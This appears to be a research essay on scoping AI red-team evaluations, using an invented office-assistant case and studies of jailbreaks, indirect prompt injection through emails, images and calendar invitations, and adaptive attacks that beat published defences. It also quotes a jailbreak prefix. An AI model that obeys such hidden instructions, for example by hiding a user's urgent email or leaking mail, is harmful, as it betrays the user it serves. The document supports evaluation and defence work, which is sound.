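# Fixing the scope of AI red-team evaluations, and whether new attack classes may be added late

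## How an AI red-team evaluation is planned, run and used

An AI red-team evaluation is a planned test in which people or programs attack an AI system to find out whether its safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure against harmful outputs or actions, such as training a language model to refuse certain requests or filtering out dangerous text before it reaches the model. Companies run these tests on their own products, usually before release, and outside firms and government institutes run them too.

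Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red team" to US war planning in the 1960s, where a red team modelled the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security adopted the term for specialists who attack a network as a real intruder would, and AI testers took it from there. Its meaning has become looser. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues point out that this definition leaves open who should do the testing, with what resources, and what should happen to the results. The six exercises they compared ranged from crowds working under time limits to hand-picked experts with few limits on their time. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants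 at a December 2024 workshop acknowledged that the field had no best practices yet.

### How it differs from a benchmark run

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, given to every system in the same form and marked in the same way, which makes models easy to compare. But Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on their work on Microsoft's internal red team, argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that a benchmark can measure only the kinds of harm its writers already had in mind. Red-teaming takes much more human effort but can find harms that nobody had listed. In one operation, the Microsoft team connected a language model to speech software to test whether the combination could run a spoken scam from start to finish, which the paper gives as an example of a risk that existing benchmarks miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)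 says the main advantage of red-teaming is that red-teamers can adapt their inputs to the particular system they are testing.

Official guidance treats benchmarks and red-team tests separately. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency, covers only benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from its own best-practice document, even the parts that can be automated.

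### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a developer's standing instructions might forbid a chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. A user asks the chatbot to ignore those instructions and write one anyway, and the jailbreak works if the chatbot produces the email. This example comes from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which calls the attack a "direct prompt injection". Many other writers call it a "jailbreak", which helps distinguish attacks by the user from attacks on the user.

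In a prompt injection (the "indirect" kind, in the Japanese guide's terms), the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read while working for a user, who is the victim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys, the user sees nothing wrong with the summary, and the deadline passes. Such attacks work because language models are bad at telling instructions from data.

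An attack vector is the route by which the attacker's input reaches the system, such as a chat message or an email. Attacks that share a method and a vector form an attack class. The vector can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused to produce illegal content when a tester typed the request, but it often complied when the tester overlaid malicious instructions on an image. A team that tried only typed requests would have greatly overestimated the model's safety.

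### Who takes part

A red-team evaluation involves three parties: the developer, who built the system and will have to repair it; the evaluator, who attacks it; and whoever decides whether the system may go on sale or meets a requirement, sometimes under a law or contract that gives the result force. At Microsoft all three belong to the same company, and Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that the red team only identifies risks while product teams develop the remedies. Elsewhere the evaluator is a contractor. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, includes staff at firms hired to attack systems built by others. One tester in the study described receiving a list of keywords and then holding team discussions that never went beyond them.

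The roles can also overlap. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, in which members of the public attacked 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the competition, and those developers helped design the scenarios for testing their own models. This can be acceptable, since a developer knows best what its system can do, but the evaluator then needs some protection from the developer's interests. In its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute wants whoever plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but also wants that manager to have a say in the test's scope and length, given the release schedule. It leaves the organisation to decide how to balance the two.

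### The order of work

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes current practice at its simplest. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and study the results. A formal evaluation has more stages and usually begins with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they can spend. NIST (2025) supplies a common vocabulary for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the Gray Swan competition, the attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point, knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, and had a single turn to cause it. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's results as an upper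 bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

The parties derive the scope from the threat model. The scope specifies the goals, attackers, routes, access and effort that the test will cover. Access covers how much the testers know about the system's internals, from nothing ("black-box" testing) to everything, and whether they attack the live product or a copy. Feffer and colleagues recommend that the organisers also decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

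The red team then attacks the system by hand, with automated tools, or with AI agents that devise their own attacks. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. For this reason, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attempt, and to keep logs. After scoring, the evaluator writes a report, the developer plans and makes repairs, and the red team attacks again where necessary. Microsoft went through several such rounds with its Phi-3 models. Retesting also guards against new vulnerabilities that the repairs can introduce.

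In the Japanese guide's fifteen-step process, the team sets the scope and schedule at step three, but develops risk scenarios and concrete attack scenarios only at steps six and seven. A team that follows this order agrees on a plan before doing the analysis that suggests most of the attacks, so even a careful team can expect to discover some attacks after planning.

### Scoring and the attack success rate

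A person or an automated system has to judge whether each attack worked. The Gray Swan competition used two judges for most scenarios. A program checked whether the model had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the model's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or attack goals judged successful. The competition logged 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, an overall rate of 3.2%, with individual models between 0.5% and 8.5%. The rate depends on the denominator. Participants could see the reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they made 67,634 submissions. Dividing successes by submissions instead of attempts would give 12.8%.

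In studies of jailbreaks the unit is often the goal, for example "obtain instructions for a phishing website", and researchers may count a goal as met if any one of many tries succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the number of tries affects the result. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses per goal and the second on one final response, so the gap may be due more to the counting than to the methods.

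Judges also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake can vary between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system the judge raises false alarms more often than it misses successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other it misses successes more often, and the measured rate is 46%.

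### Two purposes

People run red-team evaluations for two purposes that are in tension. One is to find weaknesses that nobody knew about. A single successful attack can be enough for this, without a success rate or a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a success an "existence proof". According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and an evaluation in which every attack fails may have had too little time or the wrong testers. Testers search best when they are free to follow leads, but freedom alone doesn't ensure that they search widely. Feffer and colleagues found that testers under time pressure kept returning to areas where harmful outputs were easy to get and neglected harder ones.

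The other purpose is to measure systems, so that a buyer can compare them or an authority can pass or fail them. This requires testing each system under the same conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists factors that can change a red team's results, including the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. A tester who changes any of these halfway through may learn more about the system but spoil the comparison.

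Most organisers want both to compare models and to discover new failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated attacker and argues that fixed test suites are useful for comparison, but that a red-team system should also discover new failures. The Gray Swan competition ranked 13 models and also uncovered attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 target behaviours. The organisers disguised the models' names so that participants wouldn't concentrate on a famous one. Participants still chose where to spend their effort, a few skilled ones had an outsized influence, and anyone could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. These conditions are good for discovery, but they make the ranking harder to interpret.

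This year's discoveries can become test items in next year's benchmark. It is harder to decide what to do with a discovery made while measurement is still under way.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has built an office assistant that reads its user's email, opens web pages and handles calendar invitations. The company and an outside evaluator agree on a four-week test with three attack classes and 200 attacks in each. To pass, the assistant may let through at most 4 of the 200 attacks (2%) in any class. It lets through 2 in each class.

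In week three, one of the testers hides instructions in images attached to calendar invitations, an attack that isn't in the plan. Of 100 attempts, 30 succeed.

| Attack class | In the agreed plan | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks typed by the user | Yes | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Instructions hidden in emails | Yes | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Instructions hidden in web pages | Yes | 200 | 2 | 1% |
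| Instructions hidden in images attached to calendar invitations | No | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The next question is whether the new result may count, and for what purpose. The evaluator could describe it in the report. A buyer comparing this assistant with rival products could rank it lower because of the result. Whoever decides on release could also apply the 2% mark to the new class, and fail an assistant that had passed everything in the plan.

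## What the plan fixes, and when an attack counts as new

Whether the attack through calendar invitations may count depends partly on whether it lay outside the plan. The company and the evaluator had listed three attack classes without mentioning calendars or images. But calendar invitations usually arrive by email, and instructions hidden in emails were on the list. The evaluator could argue that the tester had just found a better way to run a test that both sides had accepted, and the company could reply that neither side had mentioned images. They can't settle this without a more exact account of what the plan fixed.

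### Coverage and permission

Testers use the word "scope" in two senses. One is coverage, or what the evaluation tests, which is the sense used so far. The other is permission, or what the testers may act on during the test, such as particular accounts, servers and people.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, devotes most of one chapter of its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) to what a test should cover. It advises testers to decide which risks they will explore and to ask the system's owners what they most fear, such as the theft of a custom model. The chapter ends by referring testers to existing standards on authorisation, data logging and "deconfliction", which means making sure that the organisation's defenders can tell the test from a real intrusion.

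More aggressive tests need more detailed permissions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes specifications for red-team exercises against AI companies, in which testers try to steal a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) or sabotage important work. The specifications would set out permissions separately from the team's make-up and budget, and would allow testers to run malware, deceive staff and try to enter buildings. The paper warns that organisations often restrict the permitted attacks, and that restricted tests can give a false sense of security.

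A plan can cover an attack that the testers aren't permitted to carry out. The office assistant's plan covers instructions hidden in web pages, but it presumably doesn't allow the testers to alter a newspaper's real website, so they build their own page. Conversely, if the tester in the calendar attack sent the invitations to a test account that the company had supplied, they touched nothing forbidden, even if the plan didn't cover the attack. An attack from a listed class that sent messages to real customers would be much more serious, and tests have reached outside systems. So when the parties agree to add a class late, they have to decide separately whether the testers may touch everything the new attacks would reach.

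### The threat model as a formula

Arguments over late attacks are mostly about coverage, and Chouldechova and colleagues offer an exact way to write it down. In their definition, a threat model has three parts:

*M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*)

Here *s* is the success criterion, *D* is a distribution of attack goals, and *C* is the set of conditions on the attacker. They wrote the definition for jailbreaks that use only prompts, and left out attacks that use the model's weights or retrain it, because those need a different setup. They think the ideas apply broadly to other red-teaming. The definition needs adjusting for the office assistant, because the goal of a prompt injection is an action that the attacker wants from the assistant, not a request that the user types.

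The function *s* takes a goal and the system's response, and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For typed jailbreaks, *s* might return 1 whenever the assistant writes a usable phishing email. For hidden instructions, it might return 1 whenever the assistant forwards private mail to an outsider. The parties also have to settle awkward cases, such as whether the attacker has succeeded if the assistant prepares the forwarded message but asks the user to confirm before sending it. Chouldechova and colleagues call *s* an "oracle" because it stands for the correct verdict, which the actual judge can only approximate. They also show that a precise rule can have nothing to do with safety, using the example of a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

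*D* sets which goals the attackers pursue and how often each one comes up. The goals for the 200 attacks in each class are sampled from *D*, so these frequencies can decide the result. Suppose 1% of attempts to steal mail succeed, and 5% of attempts to delete appointments do. If nine attacks in ten aim to steal mail, the expected success rate is 1.4% and the assistant will probably meet the 2% mark. If the attacks are split equally between the two goals, the expected rate is 3% and the same assistant will probably fail.

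The goals also have to be harmful by the standard of *s*. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to represent forbidden political activities in a large comparison of jailbreaks. They found that complying with one prompt would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two would not be violations.

*C* covers the attacker's constraints, resources and information. For the office assistant, it would include whether the attacker can plant text only in emails or also in web pages, whether they know the developer's standing instructions to the assistant, and how much time and how many attempts they are allowed. It would also include whether they may develop the attack on the assistant itself or must develop it on another model and then try it on the assistant.

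Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an attack instance, a single transformation of a request (such as adding "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'"), from an attack method, a process for producing such transformations. The attack itself isn't one of the three parts, and *C* governs the methods without having to name any. Chouldechova and colleagues treat aggregation, the rule for turning several tries at one goal into one verdict, as a fourth element, alongside *s*, *D* and *C*. Once the parties have settled all four, the test can estimate a definite quantity, the probability that an attacker working under *C* achieves a goal drawn from *D*, by the standard of *s*.

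### Scope by attack class, by attacker and by outcome

The office assistant's plan is a list of attack classes. Like most real plans, it doesn't look like a formula. A plan of this sort could draw on OWASP's list of key risks: prompt injection, bias and toxicity, data leakage, data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), hallucinations, "agentic vulnerabilities" and supply chain risks. A list is easy to budget for, and at the end anyone can check whether the testers did everything on it.

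But the list mixes different kinds of entries. Data poisoning is an attack, a hallucination is a failure that needs no attacker, and a supply chain is a place where things can go wrong. The entries also overlap. OWASP describes prompt injection as tricking a model into breaking its rules or leaking sensitive information, which covers typed jailbreaks as well as instructions hidden in emails. A few pages later, it lists prompt injection and bypassing guardrails separately. OWASP does call the guide an introductory primer, tell organisations to select and adapt what they need, and recommend threat modelling. OWASP's *AI security testing* likewise gives testing strategies for several key threats and refers readers elsewhere for a comprehensive list.

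A list of classes leaves most of *C* open. "Instructions hidden in emails, 200 attacks" could mean 200 messages that one person wrote in an afternoon, or 200 that specialists refined for a month against this assistant. A list also leaves unclear how to treat attacks that fall between its entries or outside them. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers released at a security conference in 2024. Most of them exploited weak search permissions in the system around the model, not the model itself, so a plan that listed only attacks on the model would not have covered them.

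Another approach is to describe an attacker and let the testers do whatever that attacker could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, proposes a standard form for such descriptions. The form has six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, 29 in all. One worked example is a criminal group of five people with rented infrastructure, intermediate skill with AI, little knowledge of their target, between $50,000 and $1 million to spend, and a short time horizon.

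Zhang wants evaluators to match the testers' effort to the attacker's tier, and to make that match "explicit and pre-registered rather than ad hoc". Pre-registering a decision means recording it before the results come in, as researchers in medicine and economics do with their trial plans. To simulate a beginner, testers might use only typed jailbreaks, while to simulate an expert they might also retrain the model and search systematically for effective prompts. Zhang also suggests a public registry of dated attacker profiles, so that outsiders could see which kinds of attacker a developer had tested against.

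A survey in the thesis shows why someone might want this. Among the safety policies of twelve AI developers, Zhang found one, from Magic, that described a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. Three developers (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) described no attacker in either of the areas Zhang examined, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without a description of the attacker, nobody can judge whether five tries or a hundred is the realistic number to allow.

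Gekker and colleagues apply the same idea to attacks on AI companies. Their attacker levels run from persistent non-state groups (OC3) to highly resourced states (OC5), and each level would fix the testers' expertise, numbers, time and starting access. They say no commercial team can fully imitate the most capable states, so at the top level they would give the testers what such a state could obtain for itself, such as an insider's credentials or physical access to the site. The experts they consulted ranked these specifications second among AI security projects for cost-effectiveness. No such specifications exist yet. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that Irregular could gain business from the recommendations.

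A description of the attacker fixes much of *C*, but the parties still have to settle *s* and *D*. They also have to judge what the attacker would think of, such as whether a criminal group with little time would come up with images in calendar invitations. The tester's discovery of this attack is some evidence that the group might, but it is weaker evidence if the tester had more time, skill or inside knowledge than the group.

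The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins instead with the outcome that safeguards have to prevent. It recommends five steps to developers:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet. A rule forbidding users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute adds that it is valuable to name the attackers and the assumptions.
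2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users from reaching the system at all, and some maintain the other safeguards over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, existing test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should either collect the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release.
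5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The institute wrote these steps for misuse by users, but a similar requirement for the office assistant might be that no outsider can make it pass on private mail. If the calendar attack makes the assistant do this, the assistant fails the requirement, whether or not the attack was on the parties' list. A developer who had followed the fourth step would already expect attacks like this one.

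If "prevent" means that no attack ever succeeds, all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition would fail, because each gave way to some attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a less strict standard. In its example, a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort a malicious user needs to evade the safeguards, then uses that estimate to model how far the effort would deter real misuse. When new methods of evasion appear after release, the estimated risk changes, and the developer has to act if it becomes unacceptable. Under this approach, a late attack is normal evidence. But the approach doesn't specify where testers should look, or how long they must search before a lack of successes means very much.

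### Five kinds of late addition

Testers can sort a late attack by asking which part of *M* it changes.

| Kind of addition | Example with the office assistant | *s* | *D* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | A rephrased instruction hidden in an email | Same | Same | Same |
| New method | A program that searches for effective email text | Same | Same | Changes if the plan restricts methods, or if the method needs extra resources |
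| New vector | Instructions in images attached to calendar invitations | Same | Same | Changes if the plan names the permitted routes |
| New access or effort | A copy of the developer's standing instructions, or three more weeks of work | Same | Same | Changes |
| New harmful goal | Making the assistant slant its summary of a supplier's bid | May change | Changes | Same |

Rewording an attack changes none of the three parts, because *M* describes attackers and goals, not wording. Rephrasing an attack after each failure is ordinary red-team work, and a technique called Best-of-N automates something similar by randomly changing the prompt on every try.

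New methods are harder to classify. An automated search for effective text may need thousands of trial runs, or a similar model to practise on. If it does, the extra resources change *C*, even if the resulting email looks like any other. If a new method needs no extra resources, *C* stays the same unless the parties wrote a list of allowed methods into it.

The practical question about a new vector is whether it gives the attacker anything extra. Someone who can send email can usually send a calendar invitation just as easily. If *C* describes an outsider who can send things to the user, it already covers the invitation, but if it names only emails and web pages, the invitation is an extra route.

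A new goal changes *D* by definition, but the existing *s* may already cover it. A criterion that covers forwarding a payslip will usually cover forwarding a contract. But if the goal is a slanted summary, the assistant takes no forbidden action, so a criterion that covers only forbidden actions would return 0 even if the attack worked. The parties would then have to write a new criterion.

None of the five kinds changes only *s*. If the evaluator decides in week three that a message prepared but not yet sent counts as a success after all, they have re-scored the old attacks without adding a new one. That could alter the result as much as a new attack would, and a rule about new attack classes wouldn't cover it.

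### Four hard cases

Suppose the testers run the same attack 25 times, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did in an exercise on hijacked AI agents. The text, method and route are not new. But if the plan allowed one try per goal, the testers have changed *C*. They have also changed the aggregation rule if they now count one success in 25 tries as a successful attack.

One round of testing can't show how much repeated tries would raise the success rate. The assistant let through 2 of the 200 email attacks. If those two always work and the other 198 never do, repetition leaves the rate at 1%. If each of the 200 has a 1% chance every time, about 22% of them will succeed at least once in 25 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by giving an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, the 160 harmful requests from Chu and colleagues' study with no jailbreak added.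 They allowed 50 tries per request and used a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88% with about as many tries, though the two studies used different judges. Extra tries therefore belong under new effort, and a plan that doesn't state their number leaves a large part of *C* unspecified. The temperature also belongs in *C*, since an ordinary user of the office assistant might not be able to change it.

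A known jailbreak translated into Welsh is usually just new wording. The translation changes the attack but not the goal, and it takes the attacker very little effort, so *s*, *D* and *C* all stay the same. But if the attacker wants a phishing email in Welsh to deceive Welsh speakers, and every goal in the plan was in English, then the goal is new and *D* changes. The judge may also be worse at reading Welsh. This wouldn't change *s*, since a phishing email is just as harmful in Welsh, but it could make the measured success rate less accurate.

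Moving a text injection into an image keeps the words but changes their form. Bullwinkel and colleagues' test with overlaid instructions suggests that this change can matter a good deal. Whether it makes the attack new still depends on how the parties wrote *C*. "The attacker controls the body text of one email" excludes images, while "The attacker controls one email" includes them, along with any attachment. The calendar attack's 30% success rate shows that the assistant handles such images badly, but it doesn't determine whether the plan covered them.

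Combining two listed classes can produce an attack that nobody listed. A tester might put half of an instruction in an email and the other half in a web page, so that each half looks harmless by itself. This combination changes *C* if the plan gives the attacker control of one outside source, as the Gray Swan competition did, but not if the plan allows any number of sources. Combining a typed jailbreak with a hidden instruction is a bigger change, because the plan would then need a user and an outsider who work together. OWASP includes "multi-step attack chains" among the attack vectors that autonomous agents create, so a plan that copied its list would already cover many combinations. The parties would still have to decide which class's 2% limit a combined attack counted against.

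### How the list decides what is new

Whether an attack counts as new depends on how finely the parties divided the list. For example, the office assistant's plan could list a single class, prompt injection in OWASP's broad sense. It could list three classes, as the agreed plan does, or it could be a static attack set, a list of 600 exact attacks for the testers to run unchanged.

| Late attack | One broad class | Three agreed classes | 600 exact attacks |
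|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased instruction in an email | Old | Old | New |
| Typed jailbreak translated into Welsh | Old | Old | New |
| Instruction split between an email and a web page | Old | Open to dispute | New |
| Instruction in an image attached to a calendar invitation | Old | New, unless an invitation counts as an email | New |

If the plan fixes the broad class, an attack counts as new only if it is quite different, such as poisoning the assistant's training data. If the plan fixes the list of 600, almost any change produces a new attack, even correcting a spelling mistake. The same wording of a ban on new classes would therefore forbid hardly anything under the first plan and nearly all adaptive testing under the second. Neither plan settles how to treat a listed attack that the testers run 25 times.

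How the plan divides attacks into classes also affects whether the assistant meets the 2% mark. If invitations count as emails, the email class has 32 successes in 300 attempts, or 10.7%, and the assistant fails. With one broad class, the total is 36 in 700, or 5.1%, and the assistant also fails. But suppose the tester had made only 20 attempts with the images and succeeded in 6. The broad class would then have 12 successes in 620 attempts, or 1.9%, and the assistant would pass despite a weakness that lets through three attacks in ten. A broad class avoids a dispute over whether the late attack may be added, but the class average can hide how often that attack succeeds.

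Both sides can foresee much of this when they negotiate. A developer who expects a ban on new classes has a reason to ask for a long, detailed list, and the evaluator has a reason to prefer a short one. The long list may well look more rigorous, which would make the request hard to refuse.

The parties would do better to write the rule in terms of *s*, *D* and *C*. They could agree that an attack succeeds if the assistant passes on private mail or changes the calendar without the user's consent, and that the goals come from an agreed set. The attacker could be an outsider who can send the user anything a stranger could send, doesn't know the developer's standing instructions, and has one try per goal. The calendar attack would then need no amendment if it pursued one of the agreed goals, but allowing a second try or a leaked copy of the standing instructions would. The company might hesitate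 to sign, because it would be agreeing to tests of routes that nobody had thought of yet, with a pass mark chosen before anyone knew how hard those routes were to defend.

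## What a fixed list of attacks misses

The company that built the office assistant has reasons to resist tests of routes that nobody foresaw. The evaluator's reply rests on what attackers will do once the assistant is on sale. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The evaluation should inform a decision about real risk, such as whether to release the assistant.
2. Real attackers don't have to follow the evaluation plan.
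3. Systems that resist the attacks on a list often fail against attacks that aren't on it.
4. A successful attack from outside the list is therefore relevant to the decision.

Some evaluations have a narrower purpose than informing a decision about risk. A buyer might hire an evaluator only to check whether a vendor kept a contractual promise to block three named attacks. The calendar attack has no bearing on that promise, although the buyer would surely want to hear about it. Even when a late finding is relevant to a decision about risk, its relevance is enough to justify reporting it but doesn't settle how much it should count in ranking the assistant or deciding whether the assistant passes.

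Attackers can ignore the evaluation plan. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is named for this advantage, since the attacker can study a finished defence before choosing how to attack it. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has plenty of computing power and knows how the defence works, as security researchers usually do. Many real attackers know less, which can lower their success rate. One defence, MELON, runs the system a second time with the user's request replaced, and raises an alarm if the system still tries to take the same actions. An automated attack beat it 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. So a late finding matters most when the attackers in the threat model could have made the attack themselves or copied it from someone who had, as they clearly could have with the calendar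 attack.

The third premise is a claim about how systems behave, and researchers have tested it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add warnings or markers to the model's instructions, and others retrain the model on known attacks, screen text with a separate filter, or run a hidden check that an injection is likely to disrupt. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. Their tests used static attack sets, or automated attacks that were barely tailored to the defence.

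The team used four families of adaptive attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress. Search keeps a pool of attacks, has a language model rewrite the promising ones, and repeats. In the fourth family, people wrote the attacks, and more than 500 joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work, so no defence faced all four.

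Most of the defences failed against the search attack. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The search attack raised this to 96%. For two defences that change only the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, did better, with a rate of 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

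These figures don't rank the defences. The team followed the test in each original paper, so the tasks and scoring vary, and they warn that the rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences. The AgentDojo runs are closer to like for like, because the same search attack, with up to 800 queries per scenario, worked through the same set of scenarios. A selection of those results shows how little the fixed attack predicted:

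| System | Success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success rate of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting (markers around trusted text) | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
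| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

A buyer who saw only the fixed results would have rated MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting far above the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search attack succeeded against both almost every time. Against the three systems where the fixed attacks had a 0% success rate, the search attack succeeded 47% to 89% of the time.

The attackers got these results without a new kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues stress that they applied existing ideas adaptively, and at a glance they noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. Those attacks also used the same route as the fixed ones, and they would fall under a class already listed in the office assistant's plan, instructions hidden in emails. So a plan can list every relevant class and still mislead if it fixes the specific attacks within each class in advance.

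An automated attacker fixed in advance can also miss weaknesses. On the 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both the automated search and the contest covered, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors the people, because many of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

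### CAISI's exercise with held-out tasks

A tester who invents an attack during a test and refines its text until it works on one task may have an attack that works only on that task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes an exercise designed to guard against this. The exercise targeted a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 that is now long out of date, but the design is still useful.

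CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's office environment, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments.

Testing on held-out tasks makes it unlikely that the attacks worked only on the tasks used to develop them. They may still work only on that model, but the exercise was meant to tailor attacks to it, as a real attacker could. The new Sonnet had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. A fixed test would have shown this progress but not how easily new attacks could undo it.

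CAISI also changed the goals (*D*) and, separately, the attacker's conditions (*C*). It added three kinds of harmful goal: running a program from an untrusted web address, copying out large amounts of the user's data, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions for all three. For five goals, CAISI also tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Only the rise from 11% to 81% shows what the older methods had missed, because there the testers changed the attacks and kept the kind of task the same.

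### What happens when the attacker's list can grow

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that more closely resembles the choice an evaluator faces in week three. The team tested an attacker made of 16 cooperating AI agents in 100 invented scenarios. In each, the attacker had to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The agents could draw on a list of attack strategies, and the team compared lists that stayed fixed with one that grew whenever an attack succeeded.

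The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the attacker could query it up to 150 times per scenario. When the more capable Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, the target resisted in 34% of scenarios if the attacker had a frozen list prepared beforehand, and in 35% if the list stayed empty. The target resisted in only 5% when the list began empty and grew during the test. The prepared list hardly helped this attacker, but reusing its own discoveries let it break about 30 more scenarios out of 100.

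A weaker attacker, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash itself, gained both from having a prepared list of attacks and from letting the list grow. The target resisted in 91% of scenarios when the list was empty and frozen, 73% with the prepared list, and 61% when the list could grow.

This is one experiment on one target. The harm was mostly notional, since the attacker's goals were random actions such as logging a health reading. The team had also switched off the defences that Google normally places around the model. As the list of attacks grows, later scenarios face a better-informed attacker than earlier ones, which makes them harder to compare. But the size of the effect suggests that the evaluator of the office assistant would lose a lot by recording the week-three discovery and not using it again.

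### Routes and goals that nobody listed

Nearly all of this evidence concerns new methods on familiar routes, though the calendar attack may be a new class. There is less evidence about attack classes that a list omits entirely.

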